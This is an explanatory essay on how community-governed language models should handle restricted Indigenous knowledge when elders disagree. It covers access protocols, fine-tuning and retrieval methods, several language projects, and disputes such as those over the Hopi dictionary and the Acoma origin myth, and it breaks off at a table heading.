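# Whose Values a Small-Community Language Model Follows When Elders Disagree

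## Community-governed language models and the knowledge they may hold

A language model is a program that writes by predicting what text comes next. In a community-governed model, the community whose language the model uses decides on its data, training and use. Some Indigenous and minority peoples are building such models, or collecting text and speech that could be used to make one, often because everyday use of their language is shrinking. Communities also use their languages to pass on songs, genealogies, ceremonies and stories, and many restrict some of this knowledge to certain people, times or places. If a model's data includes any of this restricted knowledge, somebody must decide what the model may repeat and to whom, and elders do not always agree.

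In an invented case, a community runs a chatbot in its own language. In July, a fourteen-year-old girl staying with cousins in the city asks it for the story of how Heron lent out the lake. (The story is invented too.) Her community tells stories of that sort only in winter. Agnes, an elder, would let the model tell it because the girl would be reading it on a screen, not hearing it spoken, and by January she may have lost interest. Walter, another elder, would have the model decline and suggest that she ask her grandfather once there is snow.

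Anton Treuer, a professor of Ojibwe at Bemidji State University in Minnesota, told Kalle Benallie of the news outlet ICT that Ojibwe people openly share how to snare a rabbit or tap a maple tree, but keep prayers, legends and the conduct of ceremonies out of public view. They keep some traditions for winter, when snow is on the ground, the bears are asleep and the birds have left. Treuer said most elders have the listener turn off the recorder before they start, because they can't trust everyone else to use the stories only in winter. A chatbot that holds these stories raises the same concern, since anyone can consult it in summer.

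*Reflections of a Storyteller, part 1* (2022), by the storyteller Zhaawano Giizhik, supports Agnes's view. It is a reply to readers who object every autumn to stories posted online out of season. Giizhik allows that the rule may cover oral telling, because spirits might hear a human voice, but sees no reason to extend it to writing, since bookshops do not clear their shelves in spring. Giizhik also guesses, without offering evidence, that missionaries introduced the rule to reduce the days of "pagan" storytelling, and passes on a reader's rival guess that snow once hid storytellers from the Church, protecting the stories. The web page *Coyote Stories » Navajo* supports Walter on whether the rule extends beyond live telling. It includes a request to keep Navajo Coyote tales to October through February, whether they are told live or come from books, DVDs or audio recordings.

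Some people would refuse the girl's request in January too. Shani Gwin, a sixth-generation Métis who runs a public-relations company, wrote in Policy Options (2026): "Storytelling should not come from AI." Researchers at ADM+S, an Australian centre that studies automated decision-making, showed participants a made-up "AI Elder" that could advise on culture, and the participants asked whom it would speak for and whom it would answer to.

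### Kinds of restricted knowledge

An access protocol is a community's rule on who may hear, learn or pass on a piece of knowledge, and when. An item's access group is the people the protocol allows to receive it. A custodian is a person, family or group with recognised responsibility for the item. Not every elder is a custodian. If the heron story belongs to Walter's family, Agnes's opinion may count for little, however well she knows the story.

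The limit in the heron case is seasonal, and different peoples word it differently. In Native News Online's *The Winter Solstice Begins a Season of Storytelling and Ceremony*, a Ho-Chunk contributor from Wisconsin names the Winter Moon and snow on the earth as conditions, and a Blackfoot contributor from Calgary gives the same rule about snow. The Navajo page gives months. A computer can check the date, but whether there is snow on the ground depends on the place, and a girl in the city may not be in the same place as the people whose rule it is.

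Other protocols depend on who is asking. Among the Warlpiri of central Australia, some ceremonial knowledge belongs to men and some to women. Many ceremonial societies restrict knowledge to initiates, including those of the Hopi and the Pueblos, where disputes over published material go back generations. Families and clans can also own knowledge. A Tlingit clan in Alaska, for example, owns particular songs and stories, and others need its permission to use them. A typed question does not show whether the person who typed it meets any of these conditions.

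Many Aboriginal communities in Australia avoid the name, image or voice of someone who has just died, sometimes for years, until the family lifts the restriction. A death can therefore restrict material that was open a week earlier. A model trained before the death will not account for the restriction unless someone enters it into the system.

Publishing knowledge does not necessarily end a restriction on it. *Design Considerations in Low-Resource Archival OCR* (2026), a paper on software for reading old printed Lakota, uses public-domain material but does not link to it, out of respect for tribal members who hold that the general population should not have it.

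The model can make two kinds of error. A leak gives restricted knowledge to someone outside its access group, and an over-refusal withholds an answer that the protocol allows the person to have. In the heron case, Walter would count telling the story as a leak and Agnes would count refusing to tell it as an over-refusal, so nobody can score the model's answer until the community has settled which protocol applies.

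### How a small community gets a model

Almost no community trains a language model from scratch. *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development*, an undated report from the University of Waikato in New Zealand, says that the American company Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model with 16,000 specialised processors on over 15 trillion tokens, the fragments of words in which models read text. At the report's price of $25,000 to $30,000 each, the processors alone would cost $400 million or more. So a community adapts a base model, a general model that somebody else has usually made.

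Fine-tuning trains the base model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For a chatbot, each example pairs a request with a good response. The training gradually adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the model produces responses like those in the set.

Changing every weight in a large model takes costly hardware, and many projects train an adapter instead: a small removable set of weights added to a base model that stays as it was. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Let W₀ be one of the model's large tables of numbers, with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes W₀ and learns two thin tables, A (d rows, r columns) and B (r rows, k columns), with r much smaller than d or k. The adapted model computes with

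W = W₀ + (α/r)AB

where α sets how strongly the addition counts. The product AB has the same shape as W₀ but takes only r(d + k) trained numbers, where W₀ has dk. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 with r = 16, that means 128,000 numbers against 16 million. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025), a project on rewriting toxic text in 15 languages, used r = 16 on Google's Gemma 3, a base model with 12 billion weights, and trained about 65 million new ones, or 0.55%.

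Teaching a model a language takes a bigger adapter than adjusting its behavior. *Soro* (2026) therefore raised r to 128 on the same Gemma model for its Tajik chatbot, and trained on 1.9 billion tokens. Modest equipment can be enough for a small model. *LLiMba* (2026) adapted a model of 3 billion weights to Sardinian on a single graphics processor. An adapter can be removed only while it is kept separate from the base model. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) merged each adapter into the base model before testing it, which left a single set of weights. A community that may want to remove its contribution later has to keep an unmerged copy.

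A retrieval system splits documents into chunks and keeps them in a separate store, without changing the model's weights. When someone asks a question, the system finds the chunks most similar to it and gives them to the model to answer from.

A model refuses when it declines to answer, whether or not it directs the person to someone who is allowed to answer. Walter wants the model to refuse the girl's question and send her to her grandfather. Developers can ask for refusals in written instructions or teach them through examples. The Waikato team instructed its retrieval models to reply "I dont know" when the documents did not contain the answer. The refusal Walter wants is harder to get because the model must withhold an answer it could give.

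Restricted knowledge can therefore enter through the fine-tuning examples or the document store or, less obviously, already be in the base model. The Waikato team fine-tuned one base model, Mistral 7B, only on English instructions and added no material about Māori tribes or mythology, but the model still produced answers about them, some of them wrong. A community could keep the heron story out of all its files and still find that the base model had learned a version from an ethnography scanned decades after it was written.

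### Three projects and what a user can ask of them

Few small languages have language models or test sets yet. Marivate (2026), in *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation*, reports that regional large language models support 20 of 2,144 African languages, while test sets cover fewer than 25 of the more than 1,000 Indigenous languages of the Americas.

Hula, an Austronesian language of Papua New Guinea with about 10,000 speakers, has a community-started platform called Vavanagi. Members of a WhatsApp group on the language were discussing long-running Bible translation work and wondered whether AI could speed it up. One member with a technical background then built the platform using AI coding tools. Olewale, Merx and Vylomova (2026) report in *Vavanagi* that 77 translators have produced over 12,000 pairs of English and Hula sentences. Four reviewers, the administrators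 of the WhatsApp group, check each pair for clarity, cultural appropriateness and consistency. The paper describes the review as elder-led. Reviewers accepted 91% of sentences at the first translation, and when they object, they leave comments so that someone can submit a better version.

The sentences have a median length of eight words, so the whole collection contains roughly 100,000 words of Hula, thousands of times fewer than the Tajik project had. The community has not yet trained a model on it. It plans to build a translation system first, then speech recognition. Neither would let the girl in the city ask for a story, though a translation system could translate one she already had. The harder questions may arise from another plan, to extend the platform to oral histories, traditional knowledge, place names and songs.

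Olewale and colleagues also propose a five-level scale of community involvement, based on who started a project, who designed it, who runs it from day to day and who governs the data. Vavanagi is at the highest level, where the community does all four. The scale helps distinguish real control from consultation, but it treats the community as a single party. The paper gives no rule for what happens when the four reviewers disagree about a sentence, though they may never need one for Bible verses and everyday phrases.

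Te Hiku Media, in the far north of New Zealand, has been doing this work for longer. It began as a radio station in 1990 and belongs collectively to five iwi, or tribes: Ngāti Kurī, Te Aupōuri, Ngāi Takoto, Te Rarawa and Ngāti Kahu. Its archive of Māori speech feeds a transcription tool and a synthetic voice. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that the share of words the speech recogniser got wrong fell from 27% to 10% while the training audio grew from about 400 hours to 5,000.

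They also describe a version that the team held back. It no longer lost text when a second speaker came in, as an earlier version had, but it had begun to misspell words spoken in the local accent. Northern speakers often pronounce *wh* as *h*, and the new version turned *whakamua* ("forward") into the meaningless *haka mua*. Although the overall error rate had improved, the team's language specialists judged the fault unacceptable to the five tribes. The team released the model only after more training had fixed the fault and everyone on the team was satisfied. In effect, people who knew the language could veto a release, though this case concerned spelling rather than secret knowledge.

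In *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), Te Hiku describes itself as the guardian, not the owner, of its data and tools under its Kaitiakitanga licence. It manages both according to tikanga, Māori custom, and any benefit goes back to the people the data came from. It does not release Māori data openly, arguing that most Indigenous people lack the resources to profit from open technology while others have plenty. Tikanga also governs requests for access, so two of the iwi disputing a recording would have to turn to custom and to whoever speaks for it on that occasion. The article also warns that a community that withholds knowledge to protect it may end up keeping it from its own people, so that nobody passes it on.

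Te Hiku's published tools work with speech, and a transcription tool does not generate stories. Transcription can still raise questions of protocol, because it turns a closed recording into text that anyone with the file can search. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) uses the term "productive non-recognition" for cases where a community would prefer that the system not recognise certain speech at all. Te Hiku has also moved closer to tools that people can ask questions. From October 2023, New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) funded it for two years to explore a platform that would analyse and synthesise material in Māori and English, including traditional knowledge, for decisions about climate change.

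The Waikato team tried to make models converse in Māori while running on its own campus in Hamilton, mostly on consumer graphics cards. It had little good Māori text in the form of requests and responses for fine-tuning, so it translated part of an English set with Google Translate. The results were poor. A Llama 2 model trained on that and other material produced the claim that the governments of India and Asia had drawn up the Treaty of Waitangi. Another model, InternLM2, began translating questions, badly, instead of answering them. Given a request for something about the Kīngitanga, the Māori King movement, it output "Give me a handful of kumara from the King's storehouse".

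The team then tested retrieval with unmodified models, using a Māori text on canoe navigation and later a journal article. Many replies were "I dont know", nonsense or the same word repeated. The largest Llama 3 model answered one question in English despite instructions to answer only in Māori. Mistral NeMo, a model with 12 billion weights, gave reasonable answers from the article. The search step may be partly responsible for the failures, since the software that matched questions to chunks of text did not seem to have Māori in its vocabulary. The percentages in the report's closing summary match no measurement in the tests and are best left aside. The tests end with models from mid-2024, so the particular failures are out of date, but there is still a shortage of people who can judge the output. The text still contains a note asking a colleague, Te Taka, what one model's answers are like,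 and Marivate finds the same shortage across the field.

Of the three projects, only Waikato's chat models could take the girl's request. Working chatbots also exist elsewhere. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can AI Help Revitalize Indigenous Languages* describes Masheli, a Choctaw chatbot by the computer scientist Jacqueline Brixey that draws on a collection of animal stories. Some peoples tell animal stories only in winter, though the Choctaw may not be among them. The same article describes Skobot, a toy that listens to a question and plays a matching recording of a child's voice, so it can reveal only what somebody recorded for it. A father and daughter working as kahu.code have made Koro, a chatbot to support Māori, according to RNZ's *Cybernetic Techverse* (2025), so a tool of this sort no longer needs an institution behind it.

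### What the data principles leave open

Indigenous data sovereignty is the claim that Indigenous peoples should control data about themselves, their lands and their languages. Three sets of principles put it into practice.

- OCAP stands for ownership, control, access and possession. A First Nation in Canada collectively owns the information about it, controls how others collect and use it, can get at it wherever it is, and holds it physically where possible.
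- CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance drew it up to make those who use Indigenous data answerable to the people concerned.
- Free, prior and informed consent means that a people can accept or refuse a project before it begins, without pressure and with a full account of what it involves.

Each of these principles gives the right to a nation, a people or a community, but none includes a procedure for when one elder consents and another does not. This omission is understandable, because the principles were written with outsiders in mind, such as the researcher in a case discussed by the First Nations Information Governance Centre (2022), who kept the copyright in stories that elders had told and refused to give it up when community members asked. An outside rule about which elder to believe would also take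 away some of the authority the principles are meant to protect. But if the community has not decided how a model should handle such disagreements, whoever writes the training examples will have to decide.

The most recent list of concerns is in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization* (2026), by the First Peoples' Cultural Council and the Endangered Languages Project, with Aidan Pine. The Council is a public body in British Columbia that supports First Nations languages, and the Project is an American non-profit. The paper warns of fabricated language, such as "vocabulary" books full of false words that sellers put on Amazon under invented authors' names. It also warns of sales demonstrations in English that hide how much worse the same tool is in an Indigenous language. It accuses Meta of building synthetic voices for four Indigenous languages of Canada from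 scraped recordings, without the speakers' knowledge. Communities also fear imitations of members' voices, especially the voices of the dead. The paper advises communities not to rush, and to consider closing some or all of their language data to the public.

The paper ends with ten questions for technology companies, covering intentions and consent, data sources, consultation, compliance with OCAP and CARE, lasting relationships, model testing, risk, responses to harm, benefit sharing, and the company's record. Nine concern how the company treats the community. The sixth, on testing, is the most relevant to Agnes and Walter because it covers how the company makes sure that the speakers it works with have "the mandate and authority" to pass on or confirm what belongs to their community. The Council and its co-authors also tell companies to release nothing openly without clear consent from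 "a community language authority". Some communities have such a body, but in others a company would be given different names depending on whom it asked and which story it asked about.

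## What elders and communities have disagreed about

A community that wants to train a model on its language usually starts with materials it already has, such as a dictionary, storybooks and recordings. Its members may have argued over these for years, and whoever adds them to a training set takes a side, perhaps without knowing it. The arguments are about which form of the language is right, who may have access to it, who has the authority to decide, and whether an earlier decision still applies. Most disputes involve two or more of these questions.

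### Which form of the language is right

San Ramón Pueblo, in central New Mexico, has about 500 members. The linguistic anthropologist Erin Debenport gave the pueblo this pseudonym, after the Catholic patron saint of secrecy, and also invented the name Keiwa for its language. *Fixing the Books*, Debenport's study of how the pueblo took up writing, reports about thirty fluent speakers, all over 65. The tribe's education department wanted a dictionary, and work on an alphabet began in early 2003.

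The committee of fluent speakers started from a word list that missionaries had written in the late 1970s and that the tribe got from a neighbouring pueblo. For each entry, they asked whether people at San Ramón used the word and, if it was Spanish, whether it belonged in the book. Then they agreed on a spelling and judged the example sentence. Most of the sentences came from a New Testament translation, and the committee found them ungrammatical or irrelevant to life at the pueblo. "We can do better than that," members said, and they took turns composing new ones.

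Tone distinguishes words in Keiwa, but the committee left it out of the spelling because accent marks might discourage learners. A learner with a grandparent nearby can ask how a word sounds, but a model trained only on the written text could not recover the tones. A synthetic voice built on that spelling could therefore pronounce words with the wrong tone.

Another dictionary project began in the Village of Tewa, a community of about 700 on the Hopi reservation in Arizona. Its people descend from refugees who left New Mexico after a revolt against the Spanish in 1696, and they take pride in having kept their language free of borrowings. In *Designing a Dictionary for an Endangered Language Community*, Kroskrity (2015), the linguist on the project, describes finding an apparent Hopi loanword for a new song in old notes. One speaker, a well-known composer of songs, recognised it as Hopi. Otherwise,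 speakers were unable or unwilling to name any Hopi loanword except one. The dictionary could list such words with their source, list them without it, or leave them out, and Kroskrity finds reasonable arguments for each option. A dictionary entry has room to note that people object to a word, but a chatbot that uses the word in a sentence normally gives no sign of the objection.

Kroskrity also disagreed with some of the fluent speakers about whether it was worth recording which prefixes go with which verbs. The speakers had little interest in this because it was obvious to them. Kroskrity wanted it written down for younger people, who no longer hear enough Tewa to pick it up.

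Communities also disagree about spelling. In *Uŋktómi & the Copyrights of the Dakota/Lakota Language*, Marlena Myles tells a satirical story about a trickster who teaches a different way of writing on each reservation. The adults fight over whose is correct while fewer and fewer children speak the language. If a project trains a model on text in several spellings without labeling them, the model is likely to mix them, which will satisfy none of the sides.

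### Who may have access

The San Ramón committee's new dictionary sentences did more than show how to use a word. Most read like parts of a conversation in which someone was giving instruction. Debenport, who typed them into a database, sensed or had heard outright that some contained secret information. Members of the language programme said that texts like these could "teach people how to be San Ramón", and stressed in the same discussions that the pueblo had to control who saw them. The sentences that made the dictionary worth having therefore also made it risky, and fine-tuning examples would have the same problem. Sentences about local life would teach a model more about how people there speak than Bible verses would, but they would also contain more information that the model could leak.

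The *Hopi Dictionary*, which has some 30,000 entries, set off a public fight. It covers the dialect of Third Mesa, the westernmost group of Hopi villages in Arizona. A team based at the University of Arizona compiled it with a large group of Third Mesa elders. Emory Sekaquaptewa, a Hopi leader from the village of Hotevilla, was its cultural editor. The University of British Columbia's catalogue entry, *Hopi Dictionary/Hopìikwa Lavàytutuveni*, lists many other Hopi contributors, including Michael Lomatuway'ma, Mildred Albert and Percy Lomaquahu. In 1997 the tribe's own Cultural Preservation Office opposed publication. Opponents held that the language was Hopi heritage and did not want outsiders to have it. The University of Arizona Press published the dictionary in 1998.

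The elders who gave their time to the Hopi dictionary had good reason to want it. In a 1998 survey of 200 Hopi people, everyone aged 60 or over was fluent, but only half of those aged 20 to 39 and 5% of the children were. People who learn Hopi as adults will need something to learn from when the last fluent generation has gone. Kroskrity lists conflicts among the researchers, Hopi experts, tribal authorities and the press, and calls the dictionary both an inspiring model and a cautionary tale.

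In August 1999 the Hopi Tribe announced that it would sell the Hopi dictionary, which was already on sale, to enrolled Hopi at a reduced price of $50. The tribe's *Sale of the "Hopi Dictionary-Hopiikwa Lavaytutuveni"* (1999) explains that it wanted individual Hopi to benefit before anyone else. Buyers had to show a tribal enrolment card, sign for the book and promise not to resell it, and could have only one copy at first. Relatives could collect copies for elderly or disabled people if they brought the person's card. Hopi villages and tribal programmes did not qualify for the discount, and the tribe encouraged them to buy at the regular retail price. A developer who mistook the enrolment rule for a restriction on access, and labelled every entry "enrolled members only", would make the model refuse many requests it should answer.

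Enrolment is also an imperfect test. At San Ramón the tribal council has changed the rules for membership more than once since 2000. Ellie, a founding member of the language programme and one of the dictionary's main contributors, had an adopted son, Michael, who speaks Keiwa and takes part in ceremonies. The tribal government removed Michael and his children from the rolls because he is "white". According to Debenport, most people at the pueblo reject that reasoning. A model that checked users against the membership rolls would turn Michael away.

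The Village of Tewa does not allow published material in its language to circulate outside the community. Kroskrity accepted this because recording the language mattered more than publishing it. In the 1970s, half of Tewa homes raised children with some regular exposure to the language, but by 2007 fewer than a tenth of homes used it regularly. College students from the village had asked Kroskrity to come back and make materials that young people could learn from. Even so, the village's elected board approved the project only in the summer of 2012, after several years and a series of town hall meetings.

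Speakers who agreed to keep the dictionary in the village still had to settle what should go in it. They thought clan names were safe to include but terms for a clan's altars and regalia were not. Clans and ceremonial societies own particular knowledge, so everyone may be allowed to know one word while only some may know a closely related one. People worried less about lapsed ceremonies than living ones, and they disagreed over exactly what to leave out. Kroskrity's article doesn't report how many people held each view, but it treats the arguments as a minor drawback compared with the chance of keeping the language. The article is free to read online and prints dozens of Tewa words with their grammar, so these words may be in the training data of any base model trained on scholarly text, whatever the village does with its dictionary.

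The Tasmanian Aboriginal Centre restricts access to its language, palawa kani, more to support its revival than to keep it secret. Colonisation left Aboriginal Tasmanians without a language that children learned at home. The Centre's *About palawa kani, the language of Tasmanian Aborigines* describes how the community restored one over two decades, until people of all ages could speak it. The policy has been to keep control of the language while Aboriginal people become competent in it. The palawa kani dictionary is now in its second edition. According to wukalina Walk's *our language*, a page for visitors to a guided walk, guides often carry the dictionary, but the public can neither borrow nor buy it.

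The centre asked Wikipedia to remove its article on palawa kani, but the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, refused. Language Magazine's *Wikipedia Rejects Copyright Claims to palawa kani* quotes the foundation as arguing that copyright law cannot stop people from using or discussing a whole language, and that such a broad claim would hurt research, education and public debate. Reynolds, a representative of the centre, told Rising Voices that most of the article was wrong and that some of it was copied without permission from materials meant for the Aboriginal community. The dispute was therefore about accuracy as well as access. Developers commonly train base models on Wikipedia, so a model may well have learned the version the centre rejects.

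The centre did want to use the internet. In Global Voices' *The Internet Presents Opportunities and Challenges for Revitalizing Tasmania's Aboriginal Language* (2017), Reynolds welcomes it as a place to show people what the community chooses to share. Some people in the Wikimedia movement have since come closer to the centre's view. Wikimedia Australia's *Respecting First Nations knowledge on Wikimedia platforms* introduces a guide built around the question of who has the cultural authority to tell a story. The foundation could have been right about copyright without having an answer to that question.

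The fullest case for opening up comes from a Pueblo near El Paso, Texas, that Debenport calls San Pedro. It shares the Keiwa language with San Ramón. San Pedro started its language programme in 2011, the same year that the person its members call the last fluent speaker living there died. When the pandemic stopped visits, Debenport (2025) reports in *Business as Usual*, the programme emailed a survey to members and had 213 replies in a week. Most respondents knew very little Keiwa, and they blamed colonisation for that more than themselves. They asked for podcasts, webinars, short films and college courses. The tribe bought a laptop for every member over five, and the programme's director saw a chance to teach Keiwa over Zoom. The team also emailed Keiwa words to a design firm outside the tribe for a preschool picture book. This surprised Debenport, because many Pueblo people avoid writing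 their languages at all.

San Pedro had more to lose than San Ramón by keeping its words off screens, because people there had nobody left at home to learn from. San Ramón still had about thirty speakers. A third Keiwa-speaking Pueblo, which Debenport calls San Miguel, is more conservative than San Pedro. Even so, elders there once let Debenport record an hour of talk and stories on a phone, for a DVD that went to members of the group. If someone built one model for the whole language, San Pedro's openness could make public some words that San Ramón would rather nobody wrote down.

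A community can also use writing to restrict knowledge, so the argument over writing and speech is not simply one between openness and restriction. San Ramón took up writing while its religious and political leaders were gaining influence, contrary to the anthropologist Elizabeth Brandt's 1980 prediction that a Pueblo village would accept writing only after its religious organisation had begun to break down. Debenport argues that writing appealed to people there partly because they could edit a text, correct it and decide who got a copy. A community-governed model might appeal for the same reason, but only if the community can still do these things after training.

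### Who has the authority to say

Edward Proctor Hunt grew up in the 1860s and 1870s at Acoma, a pueblo on a mesa west of Albuquerque. His stepfather, a medicine man, wanted him to become one too, and Hunt learned a great deal of sacred knowledge. He also went away to school, became a Christian and later ran a trading post. He kept his children out of the pueblo's ceremonies, and the family broke with Acoma in 1918. A second pueblo also asked them to leave, and they then toured Europe with a Wild West show. On their return, Hunt spent nine weeks in Washington reciting Acoma's origin myth to the Bureau of American Ethnology, a federal research office, while his son Henry translated.

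The Bureau printed the myth in 1942 under the name of the official who had transcribed it and left Hunt off the title page. Peter Nabokov, an anthropologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, later identified Hunt as the teller and found Wilbert Hunt, the last surviving son, who had been present when his father told the myth. In an interview with Worrall (2015), in *Custer to Casinos*, Nabokov places the family in Washington in 1927, but the preface to the 1942 printing dates the sessions to September and October 1928, which also fits the European tour. Penguin published a new edition, *The Origin Myth of Acoma Pueblo* (2015), with Edward Hunt as author and his sons Henry and Wilbert as translators.

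The day after it came out, the Santa Fe New Mexican published a statement by Acoma's governor, Fred S. Vallo Sr., who wrote that Hunt "never had the permission of the pueblo" to pass on sacred information to anyone. The blog American Indians in Children's Literature (2015) quotes Vallo as saying that the pueblo has approved disclosure in the past, and that nearly every other modern scholar who wanted to publish sensitive material has asked first.

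An article in the Santa Fe Reporter sets out both sides. Wilbert Hunt had entrusted the family's story to Nabokov, who interviewed him from 1993 until Hunt's death in 2007 and promised to turn it into a book. The book, a biography of Edward Hunt, appeared alongside the myth. Nabokov said he reprinted the myth because he wanted Edward Hunt to have the credit that the Bureau had withheld, and because he thought the text belonged beside the Bible and the Koran. He also pointed out that the myth was already online with pictures of sacred objects, which he cut from the new edition.

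The New York Review of Books reports that Nabokov never learned why Edward Hunt decided to tell the myth, and suggests that Hunt, already exiled three times, had little left to fear. Sandy Brown, a reader of the Santa Fe Reporter, defended Hunt in a letter, arguing that as an American citizen he had freedom of speech and religion, and therefore the right to tell his own story. In the same set of letters, *Cover, Jan. 27* (2016), Joshua Franco, an Acoma man, wrote that Hunt had no right to disclose what belonged to the tribe and that the matter was "black and white".

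The two letters rest on different assumptions about ownership. Brown's argument works for Hunt's life, his travels and his loss of faith in the old religion, but less well for a myth that other people taught him on the understanding that he would follow their rules. Theresa Pasqual, who directed Acoma's Historic Preservation Office, explained the practical harm. The pueblo shares its knowledge in stages, deciding when and with whom, and it can't do that once anyone can buy the text.

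Brian Vallo, the governor's son and a former director of historic preservation, told the Reporter that clans and religious societies each have their own version of the stories, and that they keep some things even from other people at Acoma until a certain age. Hunt's version is the one in print, so a base model asked about Acoma's origins would probably present it as everybody's. Permission from the Hunt family would not have covered the other clans. Acoma must decide whether the governor's permission could have covered them, and pueblos differ in how they decide such things.

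Disclosure can also harm the teller's relatives for a long time. When Nabokov finally appeared before Acoma's tribal council, he asked it to go easy on Hunt's descendants who still lived there. At San Ramón, a language teacher whom Debenport calls John kept a book of ceremonial paintings. The anthropologist Elsie Clews Parsons had bought the paintings from a Pueblo man with few resources. John said the painter's family "still catches hell for this." A person who records something for a model today puts their grandchildren at similar risk.

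People can also disagree about who counts as a speaker. At San Ramón, members with important religious or political roles are more likely to be listed as speakers than people who use Keiwa every day, regardless of ability. The ideal speaker there is a man with ceremonial knowledge, and only men sit on the tribal council. Ellie still had a central part in the dictionary. A developer who asked for "the elders" could get one group from the council and another from the language programme, and would need to know which questions each could answer.

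### Whether an earlier decision still binds

Acoma's lawyers objected to the new edition of the myth long before it was published. The pueblo learned of Nabokov's plans around the start of 2007, and one of its lawyers, Ann Berkley Rodgers, wrote to him that year. She argued that one member's disclosure did not excuse anyone else's: "His violation does not sanitize your action." Nabokov apologised and agreed to meet the council, comply with Acoma law and submit a manuscript by the end of the year. He wrote twice in 2008 to say he was running late, then stopped writing. Acoma received the manuscript in May 2015, and the council met to review it two weeks before publication, which was too late to stop it.

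American law did not protect the myth itself, because the 1942 text was a government publication in the public domain. The lawyers thought they could sue Nabokov for breaking the promises in his letters, but Rodgers doubted that years of litigation would be good for the pueblo. In an opinion piece, Richard H. Frost called the protest futile because nobody can make a story secret again seventy years after its publication. He allowed that Acoma might have a broader aim, to help Pueblo people gain control over publicity about their culture.

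A Penguin paperback reaches readers that a government bulletin with a print run of 3,500 never did, and a chatbot would reach more, though Frost is right that the old copies will not disappear. Debra Haaland, a Pueblo woman who had studied under Nabokov and described him as respectful and kind, thought the government should give back any information that tribes believe should not be shared. Some people at Acoma have already adjusted to what is in print. A tour guide named Jay, who had not heard of Nabokov, told the Reporter that he could teach visitors anything he had read in a book, "because it's already out there." A model trained on whatever is public would follow Jay's rule, and Governor Vallo's objection would have no effect unless somebody built it into the model.

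The Lakota dispute began with Delores Taken Alive, an elder and fluent speaker from the Standing Rock reservation in North and South Dakota, who wanted to share. She supported the Lakota Language Consortium, a nonprofit founded by two non-Native men, Jan Ullrich and Wilhelm Meya, and worked with Ullrich on a Lakota dictionary from 2005. After she died in 2020, her grandson Ray Taken Alive, a Lakota teacher, asked for recordings of her voice. He told Schafer (2024), writing for ICT and the Rapid City Journal, that Ullrich said he could not share them without a grant. Ray began posting his own lessons online, including things his grandmother had taught him, and received a notice of copyright infringement.

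The radio programme *Losing control of language revitalization* (2022) reported that other tribal members at Standing Rock had spent years recording elders and translating books, and were also surprised to find that they would have to buy the results. In May 2022 the tribe banned the consortium and its founders from its lands. The consortium's leaders accused Taken Alive and his wife, a school principal, of a defamation campaign and tried to have their teaching licences revoked, but the South Dakota Board of Education ruled for the couple in June 2023. In October 2024 the tribal council resolved to sue for any recordings of the tribe's citizens and anything made from those recordings.

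The consortium also has Lakota supporters. Its board has a Native majority, and *Lakota Language Consortium Asks Court to Throw Out Standing Rock Lawsuit*, published by its law firm, mctlaw, names Sacheen Whitetail Cross as executive director and Tipiziwin Tolman as board chair. Nine tribes sent letters supporting the Taken Alives, but the Oglala Sioux Tribe did not. Its schools at Pine Ridge use the consortium's help, and it has supported the consortium in the past. To further its stated goal of Lakota in every Lakota household, the consortium has produced a dictionary app, a phone keyboard and children's books. It promises on its website that the tribes will permanently own all the data. On 15 May 2026 it asked the tribal court to dismiss the suit, which includes a breach-of-contract claim (Lakota Language Consortium, *Defendant's Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss*, 2026).

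In this case the tribe wants more access for its own people, and an outside organisation's copyright limits that access. Both sides can cite Delores Taken Alive, who chose to work with the consortium and also spent many hours teaching her grandson. She agreed to help with a dictionary when hardly anyone would have thought to ask about training a chatbot, and nobody can ask her now. A signed release from 2005 might settle who owns a tape, but it would be weak evidence of whether she wanted a chatbot trained on it.

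San Ramón changed its mind about writing Keiwa. People there had worried from the start that written Keiwa might circulate where it shouldn't, fix one version of the language as the standard, and damage the pueblo's religion. Many believe that treating secret knowledge carefully, including the ability to speak Keiwa, keeps the religious and political system healthy. A later tribal administration outlawed writing the language, and the programme set the dictionary aside and went back to teaching by speech alone. It now centres on a summer conversation course for all ages.

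It is hard to tell how many people agreed with the ban. Leaders at San Ramón are appointed and control housing, jobs and membership, so critics of their other policies have often kept quiet out of fear for their families. Those who had spent years on the dictionary had a serious argument against the ban, because oral teaching depends on the remaining speakers, who are old. Most of the fluent speakers had raised their children in English after boarding schools punished them for speaking Keiwa, and everyday talk at the pueblo is now in English. The administration could reply that a language that survives in books anyone may read is no longer the one it set out to protect.

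Debenport prints no Keiwa words in *Fixing the Books* or any other public work, and analyses everything in English translation. Tribal members shared in that decision. The pseudonyms were Debenport's own idea, meant to respect the pueblo's care over what circulates, though Debenport concedes that a determined reader could see through them. Leaving out the words means other linguists cannot check the analysis against them, but Debenport wants future communities to be free to decide what to show. A later council at San Ramón could still publish the dictionary, but it could not take back words that were already in a published book or in a model strangers had downloaded.

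## Who decides for the community, and what each rule would tell the model

No maker of a deployed community-governed model seems to have published an account of how elders settled a disagreement about an item. The nearest case is a school app for Inuvialuktun in Tuktoyaktuk, on Canada's Arctic coast, where only four of about 100 families still speak the language fluently. According to *REConnect* (2025), the design workshops revealed a conflict between teaching the language soon and getting the pronunciation right. The community resolved it by having the language teachers check everything in the app. But the app isn't a language model, and the conflict wasn't about secrets.

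Olewale and colleagues report that translators on the Hula platform have asked to enter more than one translation of the same English sentence. The platform could then keep both versions, which would spare reviewers some arguments. Keeping both wouldn't resolve disagreements about who may hear a story, since the model either tells a person the story or doesn't. *Towards Model as a Library* (2026), a proposal for offline AI tools in African languages, lists the handling of disagreements among its open questions. It contrasts a real procedure with leaving disagreements "settled implicitly by whoever built the tool", which is what happens by default when a community has no rule.

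In an invented case, five custodians share responsibility for a story about how a river left its bed. Ruth and Daniel say the story is open to everyone, Marie and Joseph say it is only for members of the community, and Esther says it is only for initiates. All initiates are members, so the three positions run from most open to strictest. Daniel once recorded an aunt telling the story, and the language programme now wants to add the transcript to its chatbot's document store.

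| Who decides | Ruling on the river story | A stranger asks | An uninitiated member asks | An initiate asks |
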